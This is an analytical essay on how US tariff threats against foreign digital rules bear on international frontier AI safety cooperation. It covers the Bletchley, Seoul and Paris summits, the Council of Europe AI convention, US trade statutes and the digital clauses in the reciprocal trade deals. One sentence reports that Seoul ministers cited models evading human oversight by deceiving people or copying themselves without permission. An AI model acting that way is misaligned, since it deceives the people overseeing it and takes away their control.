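# US trade coercion and the prospects for international frontier AI safety cooperation

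## Background: cooperation on frontier AI before 2025, and US trade powers

Governments cooperate on frontier AI safety to understand and limit the severe harm that the most capable AI models could cause. This cooperation took shape in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. By January 2025 it had produced several declarations, a set of company promises and a few government bodies that test models. Since early 2025 the United States has also used trade coercion against foreign digital rules, threatening or imposing trade costs to make other governments change their laws on online platforms, digital taxes, data or AI. This matters for AI safety cooperation because the United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, and losing access to its market would seriously harm most exporting countries.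 Whether coercion makes a binding agreement on frontier risk less likely depends partly on how much cooperation already existed and on what American law allows a president to do with tariffs.

### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable by 2026. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses a similar definition but also includes some narrower systems with dangerous abilities.

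Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from frontier AI models, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control. At Bletchley, governments distinguished deliberate misuse from failures of control, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Six months later in Seoul, ministers gave more specific examples of severe risks in a statement published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They included models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

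One country's rules cannot contain a frontier AI model. A trained model is a file of numbers plus the software that runs it. If the developer publishes the file, or a thief copies it, anyone with enough computing power can run the model where the developer's home rules do not apply. A model that stays on its developer's servers still reaches users abroad quickly. Cowhey (2025), in *The International Political Economy of the Regulation of Digital Technology*, notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web took about seven years. He argues that by the time most governments voice a concern about a big digital product, much of its design is already firmly established.

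A government can set conditions for selling a model in its own market and regulate developers on its own soil. These measures cannot protect its people from an attack planned abroad with a model from a country with looser rules. The signatories at Bletchley accepted this point, calling many AI risks "inherently international in nature". A government that regulates only its own developers may also fear that foreign rivals will overtake them.

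### What governments had agreed by January 2025

The Bletchley signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and to develop policies suited to them, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Britain launched a safety institute at the summit, a government body that tests advanced AI models; ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the first in the world. The United States set up its own, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

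Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration there, along with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In the statement, which is the more practical text, the signatories said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and build tests together. They also said they aimed to link their institutes in an international network, which they founded that November. The day after the leaders signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to look for the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the following summit, in France.

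China, whose AI developers are the main rivals of American developers, signed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the more specific texts agreed at Seoul.

Sixteen firms accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and more joined later. There was already some reason to doubt that firms would keep such promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before public release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it answered that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

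States took on no legal duties at Bletchley or Seoul, and the texts are full of escape clauses such as "where appropriate". Companies' promises to give testers access to their models were not legally binding either.

### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a binding treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). States outside Europe that had helped to draft it could also sign, and the United States did so on the first day.

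Parties to the convention must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. The duty is strictest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party must address the risks but may choose whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Parties must also have procedures to identify, prevent and document risks. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and again after a significant change. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have a way to complain.

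Some of the convention's provisions could apply to frontier models. A party could reasonably hold that a model capable of helping to kill large numbers of people threatens human rights, and article 16 obliges parties to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the exemptions cover the areas where frontier risk is greatest. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. A developer can therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally for months without triggering the main obligations. The convention sets no capability thresholds and has no provisions specific to biological weapons or loss of control.

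Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body, and there are no international inspections of laboratories. Each party also reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party can withdraw with three months' notice.

As of late October 2026, the convention was not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* then listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect no sooner than three months after the fifth, so it cannot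 enter into force before 2027. The United States has signed but has no duty to carry out the convention unless it ratifies. China took no part in the drafting and could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would meet its obligations on private companies by implementing its AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Washington dislikes that law. If the EU weakened it under pressure, the only party to have ratified the convention would also weaken its planned means of complying. The convention is a framework, and its drafters expected that later instruments might supplement it. A protocol on frontier risk is therefore legally conceivable, though it would start without China.

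### A ladder of cooperation

It helps to sort these efforts by how much each asks of a government.

| Rung | What it involves | Where things stood in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared language | Governments describe the risks in the same terms | Bletchley Declaration, with both the United States and China |
| 2. Shared testing methods | Safety institutes agree on how to test a model and compare results | A stated aim at Seoul; the network was two months old |
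| 3. Shared access and incident information | Institutes can examine models before release, and governments tell one another about accidents and dangerous findings | Voluntary company promises, unevenly kept |
| 4. Common national duties | Each government puts similar legal obligations on developers through its own law | Seoul ministers planned work on risk thresholds; no common duties |
| 5. Binding duties with verification | States owe one another legal duties and can check that others comply | Nothing on frontier risk |

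The first rung requires almost nothing. The second, joint testing, requires skilled staff and some openness about methods. On the third, companies have to trust officials, perhaps foreign ones, with commercial secrets, and governments have to admit to accidents. The fourth imposes costs on a country's own industry. Verification is the most demanding because it lets outsiders check the work of a state's laboratories, which may also serve its armed forces.

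Governments can reach a higher rung without completing the lower ones. For example, the Council of Europe convention, which covers a neighbouring subject, would create legal duties between states without common testing or international verification, so it falls somewhere between the fourth and fifth rungs. Trade coercion bears most directly on the fourth rung, because legal obligations on AI developers are digital rules, which an American administration can treat as a trade grievance. It could damage cooperation on the lower rungs only indirectly, for example through lost trust or officials' reluctance to provoke Washington.

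### How American tariff powers work

A tariff is a tax on imports. The importer pays it at the border, and the foreign exporter loses sales or has to lower prices. Tariffs are an indirect way to put pressure on a country over a digital rule, since they hurt carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with the rule. The threat can work because those exporters vote and lobby at home and have a reason to ask their government to give way. By Cowhey's figures, the average American tariff had risen from a little over 2 percent to around 18 percent by September 2025.

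The US Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress. A president has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime and must rely on a statute (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs*, 2026). Three statutes matter most here, and they differ in who decides, what finding is required, and how quickly the government can act.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 empowers the US Trade Representative, the cabinet-level official who leads trade negotiations, to act against certain practices of foreign governments. It covers practices that break a trade agreement, or that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burden American commerce. The Trade Representative opens an investigation, asks the foreign government for consultations and then makes a determination. According to the Congressional Research Service's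 *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2025), action is mandatory if the practice violates an agreement or is unjustifiable and burdens commerce. If the practice is only unreasonable or discriminatory, the Trade Representative can choose whether to act. The determination is generally due within 12 months if no trade agreement is at issue, according to the 2022 edition of the same report. Courts review these decisions under ordinary administrative law, which is stricter than the test they apply to a president's own tariff decisions. Section 301 is slow, but it suits a dispute over digital rules better than the other two powers because the investigation examines the foreign law itself.

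Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. The Secretary of Commerce must first investigate and find such a threat within 270 days, and the President then has 90 days to decide what to do. Courts have read the power broadly. The threat need not be imminent, and the tariff need not have an end date. Once a finding exists, a president can quickly act on it again. In February 2025 President Trump used Section 232 to set tariffs of 25 percent on both steel and aluminium, cancelling arrangements that had spared several countries, and by June the rate was 50 percent. Section 232 requires a finding about goods, so it gives no direct ground for punishing a country over a digital law. But a president can offer relief from a Section 232 tariff in exchange for concessions on other issues.

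The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, was the fastest of the three. Once the President declares a national emergency arising from a foreign threat, he can act immediately, without an agency investigation. Earlier presidents had used the law for sanctions and asset freezes. The first IEEPA tariffs, on Canada, Mexico and China, came in February 2025 (Center Forward, *Trading Power*, 2025), and tariffs on almost every other trading partner followed in April. Both sets lasted until February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

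### Digital taxes, platform rules and AI safety rules

American complaints about foreign digital rules tend to group together laws with quite different purposes. In August 2025, Trump threatened substantial tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that impose digital regulation on American companies. Emily Benson describes the threat in *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She notes that the dispute predates Trump's second term, since politicians of both American parties have long regarded EU technology regulation as discriminatory.

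A digital services tax is a tax on the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country. It does not affect how anyone builds or tests AI models. Platform rules govern online services. The EU's two main ones are the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition. AI safety rules that address frontier risk require developers of the most capable models to do things such as assess dangerous capabilities or report serious incidents.

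The same company can fall under all three, as Google does in Europe, and a trade negotiator may bargain over them as a package. But they differ greatly in their value to frontier safety. If a government drops a digital services tax to escape a tariff, that shows coercion can work, but the government's rules for frontier models may be unchanged. Concessions on platform rules are harder to interpret, because the officials and companies involved overlap with those in AI regulation, and a government that gives way on platform rules may hesitate over AI rules.

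## The Paris summit of February 2025: the speech and the declaration

France and India chaired the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. Trump sent Vice President JD Vance, who used his speech on the second day to attack both foreign technology rules and the focus on AI safety. At the end of the summit, 58 countries signed a joint declaration. The United States and Britain refused to sign, though both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul.

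### Vance's argument

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that conferences on new technology were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He argued that restricting AI development now would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly help the companies that already led the market. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard and other countries' partner of choice; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the administration's AI policy would favour workers.

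Vance said that the United States had every component of the AI industry, from chip design to applications, and wanted to work with other countries. But he said that trust between partners required international regulatory regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it, and he asked Europeans in particular to be more optimistic. He therefore did not reject international rules as such, but he gave no example of a rule on dangerous capabilities that Washington could accept.

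He credited light regulation for America's lead in AI investment. He expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028, and he invited other countries to follow the American model if it made sense for them. He then warned that the administration was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He added that doing so would be a terrible mistake for those countries too.

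Vance's examples of onerous rules had little to do with frontier risk. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from online predators, but said that keeping adults from opinions a government dislikes was quite different. He also criticised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for imposing compliance costs on smaller firms, and said some had blocked European users as a result. He did not name the EU's AI Act or mention tariffs.

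Vance then said that power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, not "hand-wringing about safety." He also questioned the motives of those who ask for safety rules, saying that when a dominant company requests regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. This worry is reasonable for regulation in general, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. Vance did not distinguish rules that cover only the most capable models, where the worry is weaker because such rules bind mainly the few rich companies that can afford to train those models.

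Vance's speech combined two complaints that Washington could have kept separate, one about platform and data rules and the other about AI safety. In both cases he described governments burdening American innovators out of excessive caution, and he connected both with censorship. Other governments could not tell from the speech which rules Washington would regard as "tightening the screws" on American tech companies. Washington might accept a requirement to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons, or it might object to it as it does to the Digital Services Act.

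Vance did discuss severe harm, but mostly as something foreign adversaries might cause. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten everyone. He warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, comparing them to past purchases of subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Near the end he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword and likened AI to it, since both could be dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. He said safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". The speech left some room for security cooperation among allies and very little for cooperation with China. It did not address the possibility that a well-meaning American developer might lose control of a model.

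### What the declaration asked of its signatories

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is a text of six short paragraphs. In the official English version, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without concentrated markets
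- good effects on work
- environmental sustainability
- better coordinated international governance

They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

The declaration contained few concrete actions. A group of founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI", meant to support shared data, models and technical assistance. The French presidency's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (Élysée, 2025), lists nine founding members, including France, India, Germany and Kenya. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories on its effects on jobs, but signing created almost no work for governments outside the founding group.

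The declaration deals with safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it does not take up the risk thresholds planned at Seoul. Paris stayed on the first rung of the ladder of cooperation, which is shared language, and its language was weaker than Bletchley's.

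The official list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Press counts vary from 61 countries in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, for example, to 63 signatories on Climate Action, an environmental news site. Early lists probably explain some of the variation. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as the OECD and the company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which is on the official list.

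China signed the declaration, as did India and close American allies such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. China's signature is weak evidence that it would accept rules on frontier models, since the Paris text asked for less than the Seoul texts, which it had not signed. Perhaps more interesting, China announced a new body around the time of the summit as its answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute. Laura Caroli reports this in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and adds that the body works somewhat differently from the American and British institutes.

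### The American refusal

The United States' decision not to sign probably surprised few people who had followed the drafts. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January and predicted that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put off the new administration. The day before Vance spoke, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) cited sources who thought the United States was unlikely to sign. It also reported that the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting.

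Neither Washington nor London explained at first why it had not signed the declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. The American reasons are therefore known mainly from press reports. According to CSIS, US officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, citing Politico, also attributes the refusal to the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI.

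If those reports are right, the refusal had little to do with frontier risk, which the declaration barely mentioned. The episode is good evidence that the administration would refuse to sign even an undemanding multilateral text if it disliked the wording, but poor evidence of how it would treat a narrow agreement on, say, biological weapons.

### The British refusal

Britain's public reasons for not signing differed from the reported American ones. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that it did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington, with its spokesman saying in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025)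 that "This isn't about the US" and that the decision reflected Britain's national interest.

Members of Parliament and peers pressed for details with little success. In a written answer in March, the minister Feryal Clark said that Britain had worked hard to agree a text but could not reach agreement on every part (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted removed. The minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with precise details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), wrote to a different peer, repeating the February explanation almost word for word and identifying no disputed passage.

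Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, mention speculation that Britain had mostly wanted to side with the United States to encourage further engagement. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* also points to strategic alignment with Washington, along with an older British preference for lighter rules. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that refusing to sign, whatever the motive, put at risk Britain's standing as a leader on safe AI.

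Some evidence supports the British government. The declaration did contain little about security, the subject in which Britain's safety institute had invested most heavily. Britain also signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the summit, so it was not simply repeating Washington's reported objections. However, signing a vague declaration commits a country to little, and Japan, Canada and Australia, which also care about national security, signed this one. The declaration covered only civil uses of AI, but according to a footnote, so had earlier summits, and Britain had accepted their texts.

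Britain could easily have had both motives. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He also said that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Most plausibly, Britain had real objections to the text, and Washington's refusal made it easier to act on them. But no public document shows that the United States asked Britain to refuse or threatened it.

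### How far Paris had moved before the speech

The French organisers had already done much to push safety off the agenda before Vance arrived in Paris. The Bletchley meeting was an "AI Safety Summit", while France called its own an "AI Action Summit" and gave it a much wider range of topics. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which helped it attract investors but, in CSIS's view, made consensus much harder. Jessica Galissaire, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2025), similarly explained the declaration's weak text by saying that countries tend to settle on platitudes when so many draft together.

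France also had commercial reasons to prefer optimism. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI investment in the country and advertised its nuclear electricity to developers. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with more than a hundred contributors, was discussed in a back room. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants had to present work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

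European leaders also wanted lighter regulation, but did not go as far as Vance. Macron told the summit that he favoured cutting red tape but that people still needed regulation to trust AI, DW reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who left without hearing her. She stressed action, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025; *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). She spoke too soon after Vance to give a considered response to his speech, although she and Macron had known for weeks what kind of administration they were dealing with.

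Safety researchers were criticizing the declaration well before Vance spoke. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, called its silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI said the leaked draft contained no action on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Others, including the Oxford scholars, welcomed the shift in focus from existential threats to work, human rights and sustainability.

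Vance's speech on 11 February cannot have weakened the declaration's safety paragraph, because negotiators had already settled it. The paragraph in the draft of 30 January is identical to the final one. It also appears unchanged in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which EU officials circulated on 7 February. Member states had finished voting on the EU's endorsement on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

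It is harder to rule out that the organisers trimmed earlier versions in the hope of an American signature, since the leaked draft dates from ten days after Trump's inauguration. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that they were scaling back their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. Yet they kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the declaration's title, which would be odd if they were trying to please the new administration, because Washington reportedly objected to those words. France's wish to attract investment, together with the size of the meeting, explains the thin safety text at least as well.

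Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but the change also fits its government's stated complaint that the declaration neglected national security. The timing alone does not show which explanation is correct.

American influence is easiest to see in the missing signature and in Vance's warning to foreign governments, though he did not yet attach a penalty to that warning. The BBC noted that Trump's new steel and aluminium tariffs would affect Britain and the EU, and that Britain was not expected to retaliate immediately. Those tariffs gave allies a reason to be careful with Washington, but they were not a response to anyone's digital rules.

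## How the United States uses trade against foreign digital rules

On 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's warning in Paris, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), which made tariffs the stated response to foreign taxes and regulations that unfairly burden American companies. The method that grew out of it has four steps. American officials name a foreign rule as a trade barrier, threaten tariffs on unrelated goods, and write the other government's concession into a trade deal. They then keep the option of imposing new tariffs, even after that government has signed.

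### Naming a rule as a trade barrier

The memorandum applies to foreign fines, taxes and other burdens that are "discriminatory" or "disproportionate", or that are meant to move large sums or intellectual property from American companies to a foreign government or the firms it favours. In choosing a response, officials must also consider regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies. Many AI safety rules would fit that description, since requiring companies to test a model before release can delay it. But the memorandum does not mention AI, and its examples include digital services taxes, limits on moving data across borders, and rules that make streaming services pay for local productions.

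Trump told the Trade Representative to decide whether to challenge Canada's digital services tax and whether to renew Section 301 investigations into those of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The first Trump administration had opened those investigations in 2019 and 2020. The Trade Representative also had to set up a channel for American businesses to report foreign rules that harm them disproportionately. Other officials had to look for EU and British practices that lead American companies to moderate content. The Treasury had to consider section 891 of the tax code, which lets a president double American taxes on the citizens and companies of a country that taxes Americans in a discriminatory way.

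The Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers serves the same purpose. The March 2025 edition listed the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*. A year later, the office described how its new trade deals addressed the barriers it had identified, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). A listing has no legal effect, but the report gives American negotiators a ready set of demands.

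### The case that foreign rules single out American firms

*Defending American Tech in Global Markets*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives a detailed version of the American complaint. ITIF is a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. It argues that governments seldom name American companies in a law and instead set thresholds that cover them. Many digital services taxes, for example, apply only to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue. They also tax revenue rather than profit, so a company pays even when it is losing money.

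ITIF makes the same argument about the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. The thresholds include €7.5 billion in annual European turnover, a market value of €75 billion and more than 45 million monthly users. Five of the seven companies the EU designated are American. The best evidence of intent in ITIF's paper is a remark by Andreas Schwab, who steered the law through the European Parliament. He had said that the law should focus on the five largest firms and that the EU should not include a European gatekeeper just to please the United States.

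ITIF's figures on privacy fines are less convincing. By its count, American companies had paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines by April 2025, although they supplied only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information technology services. But import shares do not measure how much personal data a company handles, and American firms run most of Europe's largest consumer platforms. A rule for very large platforms will therefore apply mostly to American companies, whatever its purpose. The EU has also used its rules to investigate Chinese companies, including AliExpress, Shein, Temu and TikTok, according to Emily Benson's analysis for CSIS, though she agrees that the gatekeeper rules were initially aimed at American firms.

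### Threatening tariffs on unrelated goods

Trump's August 2025 threat covered countries with digital "taxes, legislation or regulations". He wrote that such measures "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology", making no exception for rules with an honest purpose. Read literally, the threat would cover countries with a law on frontier models.

Trump's next major threat targeted only digital services taxes but was much larger. On 26 June 2026 he wrote that any country imposing such a tax on American companies "will immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all the goods it sends to the United States. South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he singled out European countries he believed were about to adopt such taxes. He did not make clear whether countries that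 already had a digital services tax, such as France and Britain, would have to repeal it.

In most negotiations, the tariff came before the digital demand. Trump justified his April 2025 tariffs mainly by American trade deficits, then offered relief to countries that made deals. *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, Manak's guide for the Council on Foreign Relations, records that Cambodia's rate fell from 49 percent to 19 percent, Indonesia's from 32 to 19, and Malaysia's from 24 to 19. Each government made digital concessions as part of a much larger package that also covered farm goods, aircraft purchases and export controls. A country that sells clothes or electronics to Americans and has few large technology companies of its own may have seen giving up future digital rules as a small concession for lower tariffs.

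### The clause in the trade deals

On 26 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed one of the first of these deals, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025). Under Article 3.1, Malaysia "shall not impose digital services taxes, or similar taxes," that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". Under Article 3.2, Malaysia must facilitate digital trade and, in particular, avoid "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products sold in digital form.

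A measure discriminates in law if its text treats companies differently because of their nationality, as a tax on foreign platforms alone would. It discriminates in fact if its text is neutral but the burden falls unfairly on foreign companies. A standard example is a tax with a revenue threshold just above the largest domestic firm's revenue. The agreement does not define either kind or specify how uneven a burden must be to count as discrimination.

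The phrase "in law or in fact" appears in the article on digital services taxes but not in Article 3.2, which covers other digital measures. Malaysia could argue that the drafters left it out on purpose, so that Article 3.2 forbids only open discrimination. The United States could answer that in trade law the word "discriminate" usually covers discrimination in fact as well. Both readings are plausible, and the difference matters a great deal for AI safety rules, which are unlikely to mention nationality and so would probably be open to challenge only under the American reading.

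Article 3.2 also has a footnote stating that "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest." CSIS found no such reservation in the other signed agreements it examined, with Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Cambodia, which otherwise use nearly identical language. The footnote helps Malaysia, though perhaps not much, because it begins with "For greater certainty", which treaty drafters normally use to clarify a duty rather than to create an exception to it. It also does not address measures that serve the public interest and fall mainly on American companies.

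Malaysia has interpreted its promises narrowly. Its service tax on digital services raised about $387 million in 2024. The country agreed only to apply the tax without discriminating against American companies, not to abolish it, according to a Malaysian ministry document cited in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025), a study for the trade monitoring group Global Trade Alert.

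By August 2026 the United States had signed ten such agreements, according to USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions*, a list kept by the Office of the US Trade Representative:

| Partner | Signed |
|---|---|
| Malaysia and Cambodia | 26 October 2025 |
| El Salvador | 29 January 2026 |
| Guatemala | 30 January 2026 |
| Argentina | 5 February 2026 |
| Bangladesh | 9 February 2026 |
| Taiwan | 12 February 2026 |
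| Indonesia | 19 February 2026 |
| Ecuador | 13 March 2026 |
| Jordan | 21 July 2026 |

The EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Thailand, Vietnam, India and others have only framework deals or joint statements, which generally set out intentions and plans for further negotiations. Britain's deal states that it is not legally binding.

Signing an agreement does not put it into force. None of the six that CSIS surveyed in early 2026 had taken effect, because the governments had not finished their domestic procedures. USTR's list gives the dates of signing but not of entry into force. Malaysia's agreement takes effect 60 days after both sides certify that they have completed their procedures, unless they agree on another date. In July 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify, according to The Star's *MPs to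 be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Five opposition MPs had meanwhile gone to court over the deal. The delay had not obviously hurt Malaysia's trade with the United States, which rose 10.1% in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

### Testing the clause on an AI safety rule

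Suppose that Malaysia required developers to report serious incidents involving any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that only American and Chinese models had crossed this threshold. The rule would not discriminate in law, because it would not mention nationality.

An American lawyer could still argue that Malaysia's reporting rule discriminates in fact. Every company that had to report would be foreign, while Malaysian developers selling smaller models to the same customers would be exempt. The threshold would look like the €750 million revenue line in a digital services tax, which is neutral on paper but too high for any local company to reach. Pointing out that Chinese developers also had to report would help Malaysia only a little, because a rule can favour domestic companies over all foreign ones.

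The best answer to a charge of discrimination is that the threshold is based on risk. It is set by computing power, a rough guide to a model's abilities, and a small model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon has no incident of that kind to report. A Malaysian company above the threshold would have the same duty to report as an American one. The main complaint about digital services taxes is that they move money or customers to local rivals, which reporting does not do. California also adopted a law in 2025 that requires developers above a similar threshold to report critical safety incidents, so it would be hard to describe the design as anti-American. The Trump administration dislikes state AI laws too, but it objects to them because they regulate AI, rather than because they discriminate against American companies.

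Malaysia's weak point would be the threshold. Developers keep getting more ability out of less computing, so a local model below the threshold might eventually be as dangerous as a foreign one above it. If Malaysia did not regulate that local model, the American complaint would become much stronger. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting a regulator cover smaller models that show dangerous abilities in tests, and by publishing their technical reasons for the threshold. They would also need to avoid remarks like Schwab's.

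This answer should win on the merits, but the agreement provides no neutral tribunal to hear it. Under Article 7.4, a government that believes the other has broken the agreement should seek consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law. The United States would therefore judge its own complaint. It would not have to prove discrimination, because Section 301 also covers practices that are merely "unreasonable".

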